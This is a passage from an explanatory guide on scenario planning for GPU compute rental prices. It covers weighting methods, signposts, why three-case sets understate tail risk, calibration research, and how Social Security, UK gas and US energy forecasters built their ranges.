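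Schneider's side replies that readers will supply probabilities if the authors don't. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) observe in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that users given no further guidance sometimes pick a few scenarios or treat them all as equally probable. The 40 scenarios from 2000 came without probabilities, and most later studies used only two or three of them, according to *Global-Change Scenarios*.

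A probability does not have to come from a long record. A 2001 IPCC report described subjective probabilities as degrees of belief that combine objective and subjective evidence, and decision analysts routinely use such judgements to compare choices. A team choosing between a one-year contract at a known rate and paying by the hour has to judge how likely a price rise is. If it writes down its probability, colleagues can see the judgement and dispute it.

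A small buyer of compute has a stronger reason to use probabilities than the IPCC had. The buyer's decisions don't affect the market, so the circularity disappears. The price is a single number, several companies publish an index of it, and the outcome will be known within two years, so the planner can learn from mistakes. But the usable record of rental prices covers only about three years, during which the trend reversed. The planner can therefore assign rough probabilities to the price but not to the stories, since many different stories could lead to $5.60.

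### Two ways to weight three prices

Percentiles give the probability attached to each price a precise meaning. In the example, let $1.40 be the 10th percentile of prices at the end of 2028, $2.80 the 50th (the median) and $5.60 the 90th. The planner then believes there is a one in ten chance of a price below $1.40 and the same chance of a price above $5.60.

These percentiles apply to the price, not the drivers. If the planner had chosen one-in-ten extremes for both demand and supply, a price of $5.60 would require both extremes at once. The chance of a price above $5.60 would then be only about 4%, assuming the drivers are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves. For $5.60 to be a one-in-ten price, each driver value need only be about a one-in-six extreme.

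A three-point approximation replaces the whole range of possible prices with these three, each with a weight. In a 1972 memo at the oil company Exxon, Roy Swanson proposed weights of 30%, 40% and 30% for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, as a quick way to estimate the average size of oil reserves. On the example's prices this gives:

0.30 × $1.40 + 0.40 × $2.80 + 0.30 × $5.60 = $3.22

The $5.60 price has a weight of 30%, although only 10% of outcomes are worse, because each price represents a group of outcomes. The group around $5.60 includes prices somewhat below it as well as all those above.

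The mean is 15% above the base price because doubling adds $2.80 to the price, whereas halving subtracts only $1.40. A team that must buy a fixed number of hours and budgets at the base price will, on average, budget too little. A team with a fixed sum to spend needs to calculate the average number of hours it can buy instead.

The statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey published another approximation in 1965, after testing many candidates. It uses the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, with weights of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5%. The planner can't simply put these weights on the same three prices, because a one in twenty price is more extreme than a one in ten price. If the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve, the example's 5th and 95th percentiles are $1.15 and $6.82:

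0.185 × $1.15 + 0.63 × $2.80 + 0.185 × $6.82 = $3.24

The two means differ by two cents, but the methods differ more in how well they reproduce the spread of outcomes. *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) cites a test on a range of bounded distributions. The average error in the mean was tiny for both methods, but the error in the variance, a measure of spread, was 0.46% for Pearson and Tukey's weights and 2.7% for Swanson's. The paper also shows that Swanson's weights do much worse on strongly lopsided distributions.

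*Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* (Hammond and Bickel, 2013) extended such tests to about 2,800 points covering a much wider variety of shapes. Of the older shortcuts, Hammond and Bickel recommend Pearson and Tukey's as a good general choice. But they also cite two studies from 1980 in which people estimated 10th and 90th percentiles more accurately than 5th and 95th. A better formula helps little if its inputs are worse, and few people could sensibly estimate the 5th or 95th percentile of compute prices from three years of data, so the 10th and 90th seem the better choice here.

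Errors in the percentiles change the mean far more than the choice of weights does. Another shortcut, common in the oil industry, puts weights of 25%, 50% and 25% on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and gives the example a mean of $3.15 instead of Swanson's $3.22. If the true 90th percentile were $7.00 instead of $5.60, Swanson's mean would rise to $3.64. UT Austin's *New research provides guidance to practitioners for selecting a discrete approximation method* likewise reports that, for the distributions its researchers tested, the choice of method matters little to an analyst who needs only the mean, compared with the errors people make in estimating percentiles.

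People, including experts, generally make such ranges too narrow. *Global-Change Scenarios* suggests that simply advising people to assume a wider range than first seems necessary may help as much as elaborate methods. Oil companies often number percentiles in reverse, so that "P90" is the low value, which 90% of outcomes exceed. A planner who borrows their spreadsheet should check whether P90 is the low or the high value.

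### Choose signposts and review dates

A signpost has to give different readings in different cases, early enough for the team to act. The thresholds here are illustrative and apply to changes since the end of 2026:

| Signpost | Towards favourable | Close to base | Towards adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year H100 contract price | Down more than 20% | Within 20% | Up more than 20% |
| Memory contract prices | Falling for two quarters | Little change | Rising for two quarters |
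| Quoted wait for a 64-chip cluster | Under two weeks | Two to eight weeks | Over eight weeks |

One-year contract prices are the most relevant to the team because they reflect how buyers and owners judge the year ahead. Hourly spot prices change too easily. A planner who took the brief slump in B200 spot prices in June 2026 as the start of a glut would have had to reverse that judgement by August.

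Memory prices give earlier warning, since new memory takes months to reach the rental market in finished machines, but they are harder to interpret. A rise might come from strong demand for AI or from trouble at a factory, though either would point towards the adverse case. If memory prices fall while contract prices rise, that suggests electricity or credit has become the tighter limit. The planner should then rewrite the story behind the adverse case, even if the price in that case stays the same.

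The team can measure waiting times itself by asking the same five providers every quarter how soon they could deliver the same cluster. This takes an afternoon and covers the part of the market that published indexes miss.

Early readings can't separate the cases well. If prices move by a steady percentage, they develop as follows:

| Illustrative price path | Favourable | Base | Adverse |
|---|---|---|---|
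| End of 2026 | $2.80 | $2.80 | $2.80 |
| Mid-2027 | $2.35 | $2.80 | $3.33 |
| End of 2027 | $1.98 | $2.80 | $3.96 |
| End of 2028 | $1.40 | $2.80 | $5.60 |

By mid-2027 the adverse price is only 19% above the base price. One-year H100 contracts rose by twice that percentage in the five months to March 2026, so a single reading of $3.33 would be weak evidence of the adverse case. The team should therefore wait until at least two signposts point to the same case for two quarters before it changes its plans.

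A planner who uses probabilities can calculate how far to shift the weights of the three cases. Suppose that by the end of 2027 contract prices and waiting times have both been in the adverse column for two quarters. Suppose also that the planner puts the probability of this happening at 60% in the adverse case, 20% in the base case and 5% in the favourable case. Multiplying these by the original weights of 30%, 40% and 30%, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives new weights of 65% for the adverse case, 29% for the base case and 5% for the favourable case. The mean price for the end of 2028 rises from $3.22 to $4.56. A planner who rejects probabilities could instead set a rule in advance, such as reserving capacity for the team's most important experiments once two signposts have been adverse for two quarters.

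Quarterly reviews suit this set because memory contract prices change quarterly. Events such as a new export rule or the failure of the team's provider should trigger an extra review. The Centre for Future Generations found that even one or two months could substantially change the paths it was projecting, and while still writing its scenarios it had to revise them to account for new Chinese models.

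At each review, the planner should enter the current price and re-estimate D and S for the remaining time. For example, if an H100-equivalent hour costs $3.60 at the end of 2027, and demand and supply then seem likely to grow equally fast, the new base price for the end of 2028 is $3.60, even though none of the original cases ended at that price.

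## Why do three-case sets understate tail risk?

The highest price in the illustrative set is $5.60, so it offers little help to a team that ends up paying $9. Tail risk is the chance of outcomes more extreme than the planned cases, and the harm they would do. In this example, it means prices above $5.60 and waits of more than four months. Planners tend to underestimate tail risk for several separate reasons. The calculations below test these reasons on the example's numbers, which are not forecasts.

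### Outcomes beyond the 90th percentile

If $5.60 is the 90th percentile, one outcome in ten is worse, but three prices can't show how much worse. That takes a complete distribution. A simple one that fits all three prices is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. It needs only the median, $2.80, and the standard deviation of the logarithm, σ. The 90th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.2816 standard deviations above the middle, and $5.60 is twice the median, so:

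σ = ln 2 ÷ 1.2816 = 0.541

Any other percentile is $2.80 × e^(σz), where z is its distance from the median in standard deviations. For the 99th percentile, z is 2.326, which gives $9.85.

| Illustrative price at the end of 2028 | Per H100-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| 90th percentile (the adverse case) | $5.60 |
| 95th percentile | $6.82 |
| 99th percentile | $9.85 |
| Average of the worst 10% of outcomes | $7.44 |
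| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | $8.74 |

A team that reserves enough money for a price of $5.60 will have too little one time in ten, and in those cases the price will average a third more than it prepared for. Over four consecutive two-year plans, the chance that at least one ends above its adverse price is about one in three, if the outcomes are independent.

Weighting the three prices doesn't restore the missing tail. Swanson's 30/40/30 weights give almost the right mean, $3.22 against $3.24 for the full distribution, but a standard deviation of $1.66 instead of $1.89, which is 12% too low. They underestimate skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, by much more, giving 0.48 instead of 1.95. Bickel and colleagues note that Swanson apparently proposed his weights only for estimating the mean, and that others later treated them as a full description of the uncertainty.

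Better-chosen points give a more accurate estimate of the spread. Gaussian quadrature is a method of choosing points and weights to match as many properties of a distribution as possible. Applied to the logarithm of the example's price, it gives $1.10, $2.80 and $7.15, with weights of one-sixth, two-thirds and one-sixth. The resulting standard deviation is $1.85, only 2% too low. But the highest price is still far below $9.85, and Bickel and colleagues warn against using such points to work out the chance of exceeding a particular value.

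This kind of truncation does little harm if readers know about it, because every figure in the table follows from the planner's own three prices. The problem is more serious if $5.60 is too low to be the 90th percentile.

### One setting for the response to price

The three cases vary demand and supply but keep a + b, the combined response of buyers and owners to price, fixed at 1. This sum is the least certain number in the price rule, yet the range of prices across the cases doesn't reflect that uncertainty. Halving the sum to 0.5 would raise the adverse price to $11.20.

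Suppose the planner instead gives equal chances to sums of 0.5, 1 and 2, and leaves the uncertainty about demand and supply unchanged. The chance of a price above $5.60 rises only from 10% to 12%, because the high sum narrows the range while the low one widens it. But the chance of a price above $11.20 rises about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.5%. A planner who checked only the 90th percentile would miss most of the effect.

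However, a price of $11.20 per H100-equivalent hour, or $28 per B200 hour, is more plausible for a few months than for two years.

### Starting from the latest price

Planners usually start from a current figure and adjust it up and down. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on how well people judge their own uncertainty, describes this habit, "anchoring and adjustment", as one possible reason why ranges come out too narrow. The starting figure influences people so much that they don't move far enough from it.

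In the example, the anchor is $2.80 and the adverse case allows the price to double in two years. Yet H200 rents rose by 160% and B200 rents by 120% within about ten months of 2026, according to Ornn figures reported by Asianet Newsable. If prices followed a random walk with the example's spread, the chance of a 160% rise in ten months would be only about 0.3%. The H200 was the most extreme of several chips, and choosing it in hindsight makes the range look somewhat worse than it is, but a team that needs H200s should probably still regard the range as too narrow.

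The evidence is weaker for other buyers. The example is based on H100 rents, which rose by only 35% in the same figures. Silicon Data's B200 price rose by about a fifth between January and October, far less than Ornn's. Whether 2026 prices exceeded the adverse case therefore depends on the chip and the index.

Planners can also anchor on a recent trend. In October 2025, after two years of falling compute rental prices, a planner might have used flat prices as the adverse case, just before contract prices began to rise.

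### Drivers that fail together

When a planner picks one-in-ten values for both demand and supply, the chance of a price above $5.60 is 4% if the two drivers are independent, but about 7% if strong demand and weak supply have a correlation of 0.5. The same correlation raises the chance of a price above $8.40, three times the starting price, from 0.3% to 1.1%. The more extreme the price, the more its probability depends on the correlation.

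In ordinary years the link may well run the other way, because strong demand encourages owners to add chips. A crisis can reverse this. If a large neocloud fails, some of its machines may go offline just as its customers start looking for replacements. A threat to Taiwan would delay new chips and could lead buyers to hoard the ones they have. A planner who estimates the correlation from ordinary years may therefore get its sign wrong for crisis years.

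The market's structure makes such joint failures more likely. Al Bayan notes that Nvidia controls the supply of chips, the largest technology companies hold most of the capacity, and a small group of AI laboratories accounts for much of the demand. One company's decision can therefore change demand, credit and the capacity left for small buyers in the same month. In a market with thousands of suppliers and customers, many such shocks would cancel out.

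### Sudden jumps on a smooth path

In the adverse case, the price rises by a steady percentage for two years. Actual prices are much less regular. For example, the B200's price on Ornn's index rose and fell sharply in the first half of 2026.

A short price spike can cost a team more than the whole adverse case. A team that buys the same number of hours every month pays an average of $4.04 an hour along the smooth adverse path. If the price is instead $2.80 for eighteen months and $8.40 during a six-month spike, the average is $4.20, even though the price ends at $2.80, as in the base case.

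Percentiles for the end of 2028 also understate the chance that a team will face a high price at some point before then. If the logarithm of the price follows a continuous random walk with no trend, a price that reaches $5.60 is equally likely to finish above or below it. The chance of reaching $5.60 at some time during the two years is therefore about 20%, twice the chance of finishing above it.

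A team that can postpone its work can wait out a price spike, but for a team with a fixed deadline, the price in the two months before the deadline may be the only one that matters.

### Shortages that no price resolves

The price rule assumes that everyone willing to pay gets chips, but in the spring of 2026 many providers turned new customers away. The price record omits those refusals because it covers only completed rentals. A planner who estimates the tail from past prices therefore misses some of the worst outcomes.

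A team can include refusals by treating each one as an infinite price. If it expects to be refused in 15% of outcomes, its median price is still finite, but its 90th percentile and mean are infinite, which no adjustment to the $5.60 can represent.

The example's separate availability figures are meant to cover this problem, but they have a tail too. The four-month wait in the adverse case doesn't show how likely a nine-month wait is.

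### Events outside the chosen drivers

Arguing over the exact width of a range can distract people from outcomes nobody has considered. *Global-Change Scenarios*, from the US climate research programme CCSP, quotes the journalist Dianne Dumanoski on the early debate over the ozone layer, when scientists argued about whether it would lose 7% or 13% within a century. In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported a loss of around 50% over Antarctica, far beyond any scientist's worst case.

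A conflict over Taiwan is one of the events outside the three cases. It would reduce supply growth far below the adverse case, in which supply still grows by a factor of 2.5. If no new chips arrived for two years and the old ones kept running, the factor would be 1, and with base-case demand the price rule would give $11.20. Suppose, for illustration, that such a conflict has a 3% chance of happening within the two years. That is more than the 2% chance that the lognormal curve gives to all prices above $8.40.

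*A major provider's insolvency* can hurt a team even when compute is cheap. If a team pays in advance for a year at $2.40 an hour, loses access after three months and recovers nothing, it has paid $9.60 for each hour it used. This is most likely to happen after a fall in rental prices, so a team could suffer one of its worst outcomes in the favourable case. A long reservation protects against price rises but increases this risk if the provider requires payment up front.

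Insolvency may not be rare. In autumn 2026 the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a nearly two-thirds chance of default within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers charge extra for taking on risk. A bankrupt provider may also keep running its machines. Martina Raveni, a GlobalData analyst quoted by IT-Online, expects neoclouds without strong backing to merge or find a buyer, and a new owner might honour existing contracts. Still, a team that rents from a heavily indebted provider should probably plan explicitly for that provider's failure.

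Legal limits, such as the American rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips, can make the market price irrelevant to an affected customer with almost no warning.

Adding each new danger to the list of drivers only partly solves the problem, because the list would soon be too long to use and would still leave out dangers nobody had thought of.

### How well do people set ranges?

Experiments suggest that planners usually set their ranges too narrow to begin with, which makes these problems worse. In a typical experiment, people give a low and a high figure for each of several quantities they don't know exactly, such as a country's population. They choose the figures so that they think there is a 1% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 1% chance that it is above the high one. If they judge their uncertainty correctly, 2% of the true values will fall outside their ranges.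 In the studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, 20% to 50% commonly did.

Alpert and Raiffa ran a series of these tests in 1969, mostly with students at Harvard Business School. One group gave 1st and 99th percentiles, and 46% of the true values fell outside that range. Another group gave 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles, and 40% still fell outside. The share was 47% for those asked for a "minimum" and "maximum", and 38% for those asked for "astonishingly" low and high values. Asking for a more extreme figure made little difference, so relabelling the adverse case as a "worst case" is unlikely to make it much more severe.

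| Study | Task | Expected outside the range | Actually outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpert and Raiffa, before training | General quantities | 2% | 39% |
| Alpert and Raiffa, after training | General quantities | 2% | 23% |
| Brown | Quantities with historical data supplied | 2% | 42% |
| Selvidge, 1st to 99th percentile | Other students' answers to simple questions | 2% | 10% |
| Selvidge, 10th to 90th percentile | Other students' answers to simple questions | 20% | 24% |
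| Murphy and Winkler, two experiments | Weather forecasters, next day's high temperature | 25% | 27% and 21% |
| Staël von Holstein | Weather forecasters, temperature and rain up to five days ahead | 2% | 30% |

Brown's result suggests that a good price series may not solve the problem. His 31 subjects received extensive histories, including more than eight years of quarterly data for a question about American consumer prices. For 11 of his 14 questions, they could have avoided every error by using the historical minimum and maximum as their limits, but they apparently trusted their own ideas more than the data.

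Selvidge's results are more encouraging. Her subjects' ranges between the 10th and 90th percentiles, which the example also uses, were only slightly too narrow. But they were estimating things like how many fellow students preferred Scotch to bourbon, which is probably much easier than forecasting a chip's rent two years ahead. In another experiment, 32 graduate students ran a simulated factory and predicted events one to three days ahead. Outcomes fell outside their 98% ranges 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two days and 32% at three.

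Weather forecasters often do well, perhaps because they make similar forecasts every day and soon learn the result. A compute planner who makes one forecast every two years gets far less of this practice.

At the better end of the common range, 20% of true values fall outside limits meant to exclude 2%. If the distribution is a bell curve, its real spread is about 1.8 times what people believed. With the same error in the compute set, the chance of a price above $5.60 would be 24% instead of 10%. Selvidge's figures point to a much smaller correction. The experiments don't show which correction is right for compute, since most used students and general-knowledge questions, but in nearly all of them people's ranges were too narrow.

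When every range in an analysis is too narrow, the errors can compound instead of cancelling. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn of this in discussing a $3 million study of nuclear power safety, which used lognormal failure rates with 5th and 95th percentile limits at each level of its analysis. A planner who sets ranges for both demand and supply by judgement faces the same risk.

### The pull of a detailed story

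Each price in the set comes with a story, which helps readers understand the price but can also distort their judgement of the risk. A more detailed story tends to seem more probable, although every added detail that has to come true makes it less probable. The detail also makes it harder to imagine other ways the same price could come about.

The adverse story has five main parts, from agents' demand growing faster than efficiency to neoclouds being unable to borrow. If each has a 60% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has an 8% chance. Readers may confuse this with the probability of the $5.60 price. Those who find the story convincing may put its chance much higher and plan for memory shortages in particular, while those who notice how unlikely the combination is may dismiss the price too.

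The basic pattern in people's judgement is clearer than how strongly it affects experienced planners in practice. As an easy check, before the planner gives the adverse price a probability, someone who hasn't read the story can list other ways to reach the same price.

### An adverse case the organisation can live with

Planners sometimes keep the range narrow because a wider one would be awkward. An adverse case in which the project would have to stop is a good argument against funding it, so the easiest choice can be an adverse price that the project would just survive.

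In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, the engineer Morgan suggests several reasons why experts keep giving single-number forecasts despite a poor record. They may think a forecast with no stated uncertainty is more persuasive, fear that opponents will quote the extreme end of any range, or worry about seeming less expert. Some also believe that their audience can't cope with uncertainty. Morgan disagrees, because the public routinely uses rain forecasts and betting odds.

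He doesn't test these hypotheses, and they concern forecasts with no range, but the same incentives would plausibly make people narrow a range. Incentives can also widen it, because a team that wants a larger reserve has a reason to exaggerate the adverse price. One sensible precaution is to fix the outer prices before anyone calculates their effect on the project.

### Were scenarios ever meant to be ranges?

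Many scenario planners would reply that this criticism doesn't apply to them, because they offer their outer cases as examples and never claimed to give a range. *Storylines*, a paper on the physical side of climate change, defends such scenarios, arguing that people understand and respond to risk more readily through events than through probabilities. It adds that storylines can explore the limits of what is plausible and so guard against both surprise and false precision.

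The reply is sound when planners actually use their cases as examples. A team might ask how it would cope with a four-month wait and change its schedule as a result. The exercise would help whether the chance of such a wait was 5% or 30%.

This defence fails once anyone uses the outer cases to measure risk, whether by weighting them or by treating the adverse price as a limit. The defence doesn't apply to the compute example, where the prices are explicitly percentiles. Even setting the limits of what is "plausible" involves a judgement about probability, since almost any price is possible.

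Replacing the numbers with words doesn't avoid the difficulty either. CCSP describes a survey in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board gave numerical meanings to "likely" and "not likely" for the chance that a chemical causes cancer in humans. The lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000, and some members' "likely" overlapped with others' "not likely". People agree much better in some other settings. In a study of science writers, half of the answers for "likely" lay between 63% and 78%. But a team can't assume that its funder means the same number when both call a price "unlikely".

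### Ranges based on past errors

The most direct way to fix a range that is too narrow is to base it on the errors in earlier forecasts. Morgan suggests doing this for official energy forecasts by comparing old forecasts with what happened and using the errors to set limits around new ones. This method doesn't require a theory of why the forecasters were wrong.

A compute planner can test a simple rule, such as "the price will stay the same", by comparing the price on each past date with the price two years later. The errors, measured as ratios, show how wide the scenario range should be. But there is little price history to work with. The midpoint of SemiAnalysis's range for a one-year H100 contract was $2.80 in the first quarter of 2024 and $2.35 in March 2026. The rule would have been wrong by only 16%, even though the price had dropped to $1.70 in between. A planner who relied on this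 one comparison would make the scenario range far too narrow.

Shorter periods provide more comparisons, but they overlap and share the same few shocks. A planner could also use forecast errors from other markets where new capacity is slow to arrive, such as memory chips. Better data may come from the futures contracts that CME Group, the Chicago derivatives exchange, announced in August 2026. Al Bayan reports that they will cover rental prices for H100 and B200 GPUs up to 36 months ahead. After several years of trading, planners could compare futures prices with the rental prices that followed.

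Until then, planners have to rely partly on judgement, which they can improve by asking for the probability of exceeding a stated value as well as for percentiles. In an experiment by Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 34% of the true values fell outside the range when people named their 1st and 99th percentiles. When people instead gave the probability that the quantity exceeded stated values, the figure was only 5%. The groups had seven to nine members each, and weather forecasters in another experiment did better when naming percentiles. Still, asking colleagues "What is the chance of a price above $10?" takes a few minutes and gives a useful check on the 99th percentile.

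### Stress cases

Past forecast errors can't include an event that has never happened, such as a blockade of Taiwan, but planners can cover one by adding a stress case. This case is deliberately more severe than the adverse one, and planners use it to test whether a plan survives. They don't need to give it a weight, and they leave it out of the average price.

In the example, $11.20 is a reasonable stress price because two unrelated sets of assumptions produce it. One is the adverse case with a + b at 0.5, and the other is base-case demand with no growth in supply. The stress case should also include a period, perhaps six months, in which the team cannot get new capacity at any price.

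The adverse case should be milder than the stress case because it guides ordinary precautions. A team that reserved enough money to pay $11.20 for all its work would leave most of its budget unspent in most years. For the stress case, the team only needs to know what it would stop, what it would protect, and whether it could start again later.

The main weakness is that someone has to choose how severe this case is, and the pressures that soften an adverse case can soften this one too. Readers may also treat $11.20 as the new upper limit.

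### Reverse stress tests

A reverse stress test removes that choice, because the planner starts from the plan's failure and works back to the price or shortage that would cause it. *Storylines* recommends a similar approach for climate risks, starting from a particular vulnerability. CCSP describes a related calculation, "switchover" analysis, which finds the value at which the preferred policy changes.

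Suppose the team's must-run work, which it has to do whatever compute costs, needs 40% of the hours its budget would buy at $2.80. The plan fails when the average price exceeds $2.80 ÷ 0.4, or $7.00. The planner then looks for combinations of demand and supply growth that would produce that price. With a + b at 1, the growth factor for demand would have to be 2.5 times the factor for supply, for example 5 for demand and 2 for supply. With a + b at 0.5, factors of about 4.75 for demand and 3 for supply would be enough, and both are milder than the adverse case's figures.

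The same test works for waiting times. If the must-run work takes five months and is due in eight, the plan fails if the wait is longer than three months. The adverse case already includes a four-month wait for 40% of the order. Unless the work can start on the chips that arrive on time, the plan fails even though the team could easily afford the price, and a larger reserve would not prevent that.

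The test doesn't measure how likely the failure is, and it finds only the kinds of failure the planner thinks to look for. But it shows how accurate the team's forecast needs to be. Morgan recommends first asking whether a different forecast would change the decision. If it wouldn't, there is no need to forecast. If it would, and nobody can forecast precisely enough, he advises looking for a decision that works across many outcomes or can be made in stages. For the compute team, that could mean reserving chips for the must-run work now and deciding on the rest each quarter.

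## How do public planners use cases like these, and how well have they done?

Public bodies have published low, middle and high cases for decades, so we can compare some of them with what happened. Four sets are especially useful to a compute planner: the US Social Security projections, the British government's gas price assumptions, the US government's energy outlook and the Federal Reserve's stress tests for banks.

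| Practice | What varies between the cases | Probabilities | Who has to act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security projections | All the main assumptions, in whichever direction lowers or raises cost | None for the three cases, but a separate simulation gives them | Nobody, until the reserves run out |
| UK gas price assumptions | Supply and demand, in opposite directions | A 75% range, for the first two years only | Officials who assess policies |
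| US energy outlook | A few assumptions at a time | None | Nobody |
| Federal Reserve stress tests | 28 economic and financial variables together | None | Large banks |

### Social Security: every assumption moves the same way

Social Security pays pensions and disability benefits to about 71 million Americans, mostly out of payroll taxes. Its Trustees report to Congress every year on the trust funds that cover any shortfall. Their *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* covers the next 75 years, to 2100.

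The intermediate case uses the Trustees' best estimates. The high-cost case assumes fewer births, longer lives, less immigration and slower wage growth, because each of these raises the cost of benefits relative to the taxes that pay for them. The low-cost case assumes the opposite.

In the compute example, combining one-in-ten values for two drivers gave a price with only a 4% chance of being exceeded. The chance shrinks further with more assumptions. For example, if cost depends equally on five independent assumptions, and the planner sets each at a value with a one-in-ten chance of a worse outcome, the total cost has only about a one-in-500 chance of being worse than in the combined case.

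The Trustees also publish a stochastic projection, made by running the model thousands of times with randomly varied assumptions. In the five-assumption example, the result that is worse than nine in ten runs would be less than half as far from the middle as the combined case. The simulation is therefore a better guide to how likely a given cost is than the high-cost case, which shows what would happen if everything went wrong together.

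Both methods start from the same best estimates, though, and the simulation only varies the assumptions around them. If the Trustees expect too many births, the whole range of results is too optimistic. In 2026 they cut their long-run assumption from 1.90 to 1.75 children per woman, but some experts still consider it too high, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic fertility projections* (2026).

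The Trustees' record looks better on some results than on others. The projected date at which the combined reserves run out has stayed between 2033 and 2035 in the last 15 annual reports, and has ranged from 2029 to 2042 over the last 36 years of reports (Social Security Administration, 2026). But the projected 75-year shortfall rose from 3.82% of taxable payroll in 2025 to 4.42% in 2026, according to *Analysis of the 2026 Social Security Trustees' Report* (2026) by CRFB, a budget watchdog in Washington. The 2026 figure is 2.3 times the one projected in 2010, according to the same analysis.

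The date can stay the same while the shortfall doubles because almost everyone who will pay into the funds or draw on them by 2034 has already been born. A fall in the birth rate doesn't reduce payroll taxes until the 2040s, but it then reduces them for most of the 75-year projection. The steady date is therefore weak evidence that the Trustees chose good assumptions. It also shows consistency more than accuracy, since nobody will know the true date until the reserves run out or Congress changes the law.

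Congress has not closed the gap. Social Security's costs have exceeded its total income since 2021, and its reserves fell by $160 billion in 2025. The Trustees urge lawmakers to act early so that taxes or benefits can change gradually, but they cannot force them to. The only automatic consequence comes when the reserves run out. The programme can then pay out only what it receives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026). At 2026 rates, its income apart from interest would cover 84% of its costs.

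### British gas prices: a high case that was too low

British officials use a set of low, central and high fuel prices to assess energy and climate policies. The business and energy department, BEIS, published one edition in February 2020, using market data from the previous summer. BEIS (2020) gives these prices for wholesale gas, in pence per therm at 2019 prices:

| Case | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2035 |
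|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 43 | 73 | 74 | 75 | 88 |
| Central | 38 | 47 | 49 | 50 | 64 |
| Low | 34 | 32 | 33 | 33 | 43 |

The gas price rose above BEIS's high case in both 2021 and 2022, when Europe had a gas crisis and Russian deliveries fell. The way BEIS built its cases helps explain why they were so little use as a warning.

For 2019 and 2020, the central price came mainly from forward contracts, in which traders agree a price for later delivery. The low and high prices came from options, whose cost reflects how much traders expect the market to move. BEIS set them so that option costs implied a 75% chance of the actual price falling between them. It chose this over a 95% range because it wanted "plausible alternative outcomes" rather than extreme ones.

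For 2035, BEIS combined high demand with low supply to get the high price, and low demand with high supply to get the low price, much as in the compute example. It then drew straight lines from the 2020 prices to the 2035 prices. The high prices for 2021 and 2022 are points on one of those lines, so they reflect no judgement about those two years, and the 75% does not apply to them. The range widens only from 41p in 2020 to 45p in 2035, although BEIS must have known far less about 2035.

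BEIS did mention doubts about Russian gas crossing Ukraine and about how Russia would price its gas. But Rystad Energy, the consultancy that built the supply curves, assumed that Russia would decide how much to produce based on each field's costs. Its low-supply case assumed higher American gas prices, Asian demand and industry costs, and less gas from Qatar. BEIS therefore described the main danger but did not include it in the numbers. A compute planner would make the same mistake by discussing the risk to Taiwan but using the same supply growth in every case.

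Prices above the high case do not prove that the method was bad, because even a correct 75% range leaves a one in eight chance of a higher price. Two years of high prices also count as little more than one miss when the same crisis caused both. A stronger criticism is that BEIS gave officials no more severe high-price case to test. Its only stress test was for cheap oil, at $35 a barrel, the average real price from 1986 to 2003. It had none for expensive gas, although Britain imports much of the gas it uses.

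BEIS overruled its formula elsewhere. When the options data gave a high oil price for 2020 that officials and their expert panel thought too low, they kept the previous year's figure. For the 2035 high oil price, they replaced the model's result with $130 because the result changed too much with small changes in the assumptions. Such judgements are reasonable, but they make it harder to tell later whether an error came from the formula or from the people who overruled it.

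The list of editions in *Fossil fuel price assumptions* (2013), which BEIS's successor DESNZ keeps up to date, shows no new edition until 2023. An official who relied on the published set during the crisis was using market data from August 2019.

The later editions build the price range in much the same way. DESNZ's *Fossil fuel price assumptions 2023* still takes the near-term high and low prices from volatility and the long-term ones from supply and demand curves. The *2024 Fossil Fuel price Assumptions Publication* uses forward prices up to December 2026, and *Fossil fuel price assumptions 2025* uses them up to 2027. The department has returned to frequent updates and now uses forward prices for about three years instead of two.

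One problem with that method is that its range is narrow before a crisis and wide after it, because options are cheap when traders are calm.

DESNZ describes its prices as long-term assumptions that are not meant to capture short-term swings. This is a fair defence when the prices are used to assess a twenty-year insulation programme, because two expensive winters may not change the result. But such assumptions would not have helped a factory that had to buy gas in 2022, and a research team with a two-year grant is in much the same position.

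### American energy: scenario ranges against past errors

For coal, BEIS had no options data, so it compared forward prices with actual prices between 2009 and 2018. It set its low and high prices one standard deviation of the forecast errors below and above the central price. Researchers in the United States have tested this approach on a much larger scale.

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes the *Annual Energy Outlook*, with a reference case and several side cases. The reference case assumes that current laws stay in place. Each side case changes a few assumptions, so it is closer to a sensitivity test than to a full scenario. The EIA gives none of them a probability. Investors and policy analysts use the outlook widely, but nobody has to act on it.

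Unusually, the EIA also publishes regular reviews that compare its old projections with what happened. These reviews trace how one error causes others. For example, the 2014 review describes how gas price projections affected projections of gas consumption and electricity prices.

Kaack, Apt and colleagues used this record to test whether the side cases gave a good idea of the uncertainty (*Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, 2017). Morgan, whose advice to base ranges on past errors appears in the previous section, was a co-author. The team studied 18 quantities, including fuel prices, production and electricity sales. For each year of each outlook, they took the highest and lowest projections from any case as the scenario range.

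On average, only 14% of the actual values fell inside those ranges. The test covered the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, except 2009, and compared them with figures up to 2015. The width of the ranges also tended to depend on how many side cases the EIA published that year, which has little to do with how uncertain the future was.

The alternative needs only a few steps. Take every past forecast made, say, two years ahead, and compare it with the actual value. For most quantities the error is a percentage, but for prices it is

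error = ln(forecast) − ln(actual price)

because a price can triple but cannot fall by more than 100%. Then work out the standard deviation of the errors and put a bell curve of that width around the new forecast. Repeat this for forecasts three years ahead, four years ahead and so on, since errors grow with distance.

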